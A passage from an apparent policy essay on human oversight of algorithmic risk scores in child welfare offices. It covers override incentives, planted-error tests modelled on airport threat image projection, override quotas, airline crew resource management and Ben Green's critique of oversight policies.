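An office can make disagreeing easier without waiting for a new law. Polish counsellors had to justify a profile only if they changed it. If staff have to justify their decision either way, disagreeing with the computer no longer adds paperwork. In the earlier example with 5 units of blame for either mistake and 1 for paperwork, the caseworker's threshold for overriding the score would fall from 60 to 50 per cent. With 9 units for a wrong override, 1 for following a wrong score and 0.5 for paperwork, it would fall only from 95 to 90 per cent.

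This works only if both sets of reasons are equally hard to write. If "score of 16" is enough to open an investigation but closing the report takes a page, she still saves time by following the score. The office could require reasons about the family that don't mention the score. Even then, staff might copy them from the software's explanation, much as analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments.

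Explaining every decision also takes much longer than explaining only the overrides. In an office with 1,000 reports a month and an override rate of 5 per cent, at ten minutes per explanation, it would take about 167 hours a month instead of 8. The office could instead pick a tenth of all decisions at random, after staff have signed them, and ask for reasons. That would take about 17 hours and treat following the system and overriding it alike.

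### Finding wrong acceptances

Managers are more likely to hear about a bad override than about a needless investigation, so an office that wants to find the mistakes staff make by following the score has to look for them.

Airports do this with software called threat image projection, which occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners learn straight away if an item they reported was fictitious, and they also find out if they missed one. Supervisors can then calculate the share of test items each screener catches.

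The tests also give screeners practice at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Overseers of a very accurate AI have the same difficulty, because they may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one.

The child welfare office could mix in some reports with deliberately wrong scores. The caseworker wouldn't know which reports were tests, so any fear of overriding the score should affect her as it normally does. If she followed a wrong score, someone outside her chain of command could tell her about the test and ask whether she had noticed the mistake. If she had noticed and signed anyway, she was probably deferring to the score against her own judgment. If she hadn't noticed, she needs more time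 or better training.

Tests of this kind are harder to run in a child welfare office than at an airport. A fake gun disappears from the screen as soon as the screener responds, but a fake report could take an hour to read, and somebody has to stop it before it leads to a home visit. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the software's real ones, or staff will learn to spot the tests. It is hard to measure one person's accuracy with only a few tests. A worker who catches 12 out of 20 planted mistakes could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent, so the office should probably use the results to assess its overall performance rather than individual workers.

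A second caseworker could also review a random sample of reports without seeing the score or the first decision. Suppose managers discover every bad override but only one in nine needless investigations, which is why the caseworker's threshold is 90 per cent. If reviewers looked at a tenth of all reports and always recognised needless investigations, managers would discover one in five of them, and her threshold would fall to 83 per cent. If reviewers looked at a quarter of reports, it would fall to 75 per cent.

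The reviews lower her threshold by making her more afraid of following a wrong score, but they don't ease her fear of overriding a right one. She might respond by passing every difficult report to her supervisor. The office could remove the added fear by promising to use the reviews only to improve the software, but then the reviews would no longer lower her threshold.

### Published override rates and quotas

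Publishing override rates costs very little and lets outsiders notice places like the Polish job centres, where staff hardly ever changed the computer's answer. The rates are easier to interpret alongside the results of tests with planted mistakes. If two offices each override 3 per cent of scores, but one catches 80 per cent of those mistakes and the other 20 per cent, only the first seems to be checking properly.

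Managers embarrassed by a low override rate may be tempted to set a minimum. Suppose the software is right in 95 of 100 cases and the office requires each caseworker to override 10. A caseworker who catches 3 of the 5 mistakes must also reverse 7 correct answers to meet the quota, so the number of correct decisions falls from 95 to 91.

She will also have a reason to choose the overrides that are safest for her. She might investigate a few families with low scores and accept the high score she doubts. Her records would show plenty of disagreement, but she would be obeying an instruction, just as naviHealth's case managers were when they stayed close to the algorithm's forecast.

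Something similar could happen without a quota. If staff guess that their managers want more overrides, some will override the system for that reason. This would also be anticipatory compliance, although it would look like independence.

### Training juniors to challenge captains

Airlines have spent decades trying to get junior crew to speak up. On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. Investigators found that the other two crew members had either not fully realised how serious the fuel shortage was or not got their concern across to the captain.

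In a 1994 study of 37 major American airline accidents in which the crew had made mistakes, the National Transportation Safety Board found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another in 31 of them.

Airlines responded with crew resource management, in which junior crew practise raising concerns and captains practise listening. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better in simulators, but there wasn't enough evidence to establish that it had made flying safer. Accidents are too rare for the effect to be measured easily, and aircraft and procedures were improving at the same time.

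The training hasn't removed people's fear either. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline for a 2012 study. The crew members said they had kept quiet about half the times they felt they should speak up about safety. First officers were among the most likely to keep quiet, and their reasons included fear of punishment and of damaging relationships. Presumably nobody had ordered them to keep quiet, so some of this silence was probably anticipatory compliance towards a captain.

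The child welfare office can learn from this, but it differs from a cockpit in three ways. The captain has a strong reason to listen because he will be on board if the plane crashes, whereas the caseworker's managers bear little of the harm to a family they investigate needlessly. A captain can also answer a challenge, but the caseworker can't argue with a score, so her managers would need to practise listening instead. And pilots rehearse in simulators, where it soon becomes clear whether the junior was right, while the caseworker may never find out whether she was.

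American pilots also have some protection from penalties. Since the 1970s, those who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential NASA system have usually avoided a fine or suspension, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement came from the training. An office that copied the training but not the protection might teach its caseworkers to raise doubts without making it safer to do so.

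### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Rules that make overriding safer assume that people can oversee software well if they have the chance. The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green (2021) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 policies from around the world and found two flaws. First, according to most of the evidence, people can't do what these policies expect of them. Second, as a result, promising that a human will catch the mistakes makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software, and for agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

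A 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court illustrates the second flaw. The court allowed judges to consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its method secret, when sentencing offenders. It did so partly because judges could disregard the scores and would receive a written warning about the tool's limits. If judges couldn't tell when a score was wrong, their freedom to disregard it gave offenders little protection but still helped justify using the tool.

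Green also thinks that calls for officials to override software often give false comfort. This fits the evidence from bail judges, most of whom made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Green told the Financial Times, in a comment about oversight of Gmail accounts, that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

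His alternative is to make institutions responsible instead of individual overseers. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review the proposal, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Before the caseworker saw her first score, county officials would have had to show that staff could recognise a wrong one.

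The best reply is that oversight sometimes works and that agencies can find out when it does. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes child welfare staff who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. It also notes that oversight often fails, and describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It therefore argues that the law should require tests of human oversight. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, draws the same conclusion and adds that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse.

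This resembles Green's position in that he also wants evidence before anyone relies on an overseer. But it counters his proposal on one point, because approval in advance can't catch a fault that develops later. The faulty scores in Allegheny County appeared only once the tool was in use, so a hearing the year before could not have helped the families whom call screeners noticed.

Public approval can also become a formality. Councillors who know little about statistics may be reluctant to reject software that their own experts recommend, and some will expect blame if they reject it and a child is later harmed. They would then be in much the same position as the caseworker, except that they would vote once instead of signing thousands of times.

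Tests of oversight would also have to put people in the position of answering to a manager. Most experiments have used people with no managers to worry about, so an overseer could pass a similar test and still accept a wrong score at work. If the county tests whether its caseworkers can correct a wrong score, it should do so on ordinary working days, when they believe their managers will see what they sign.
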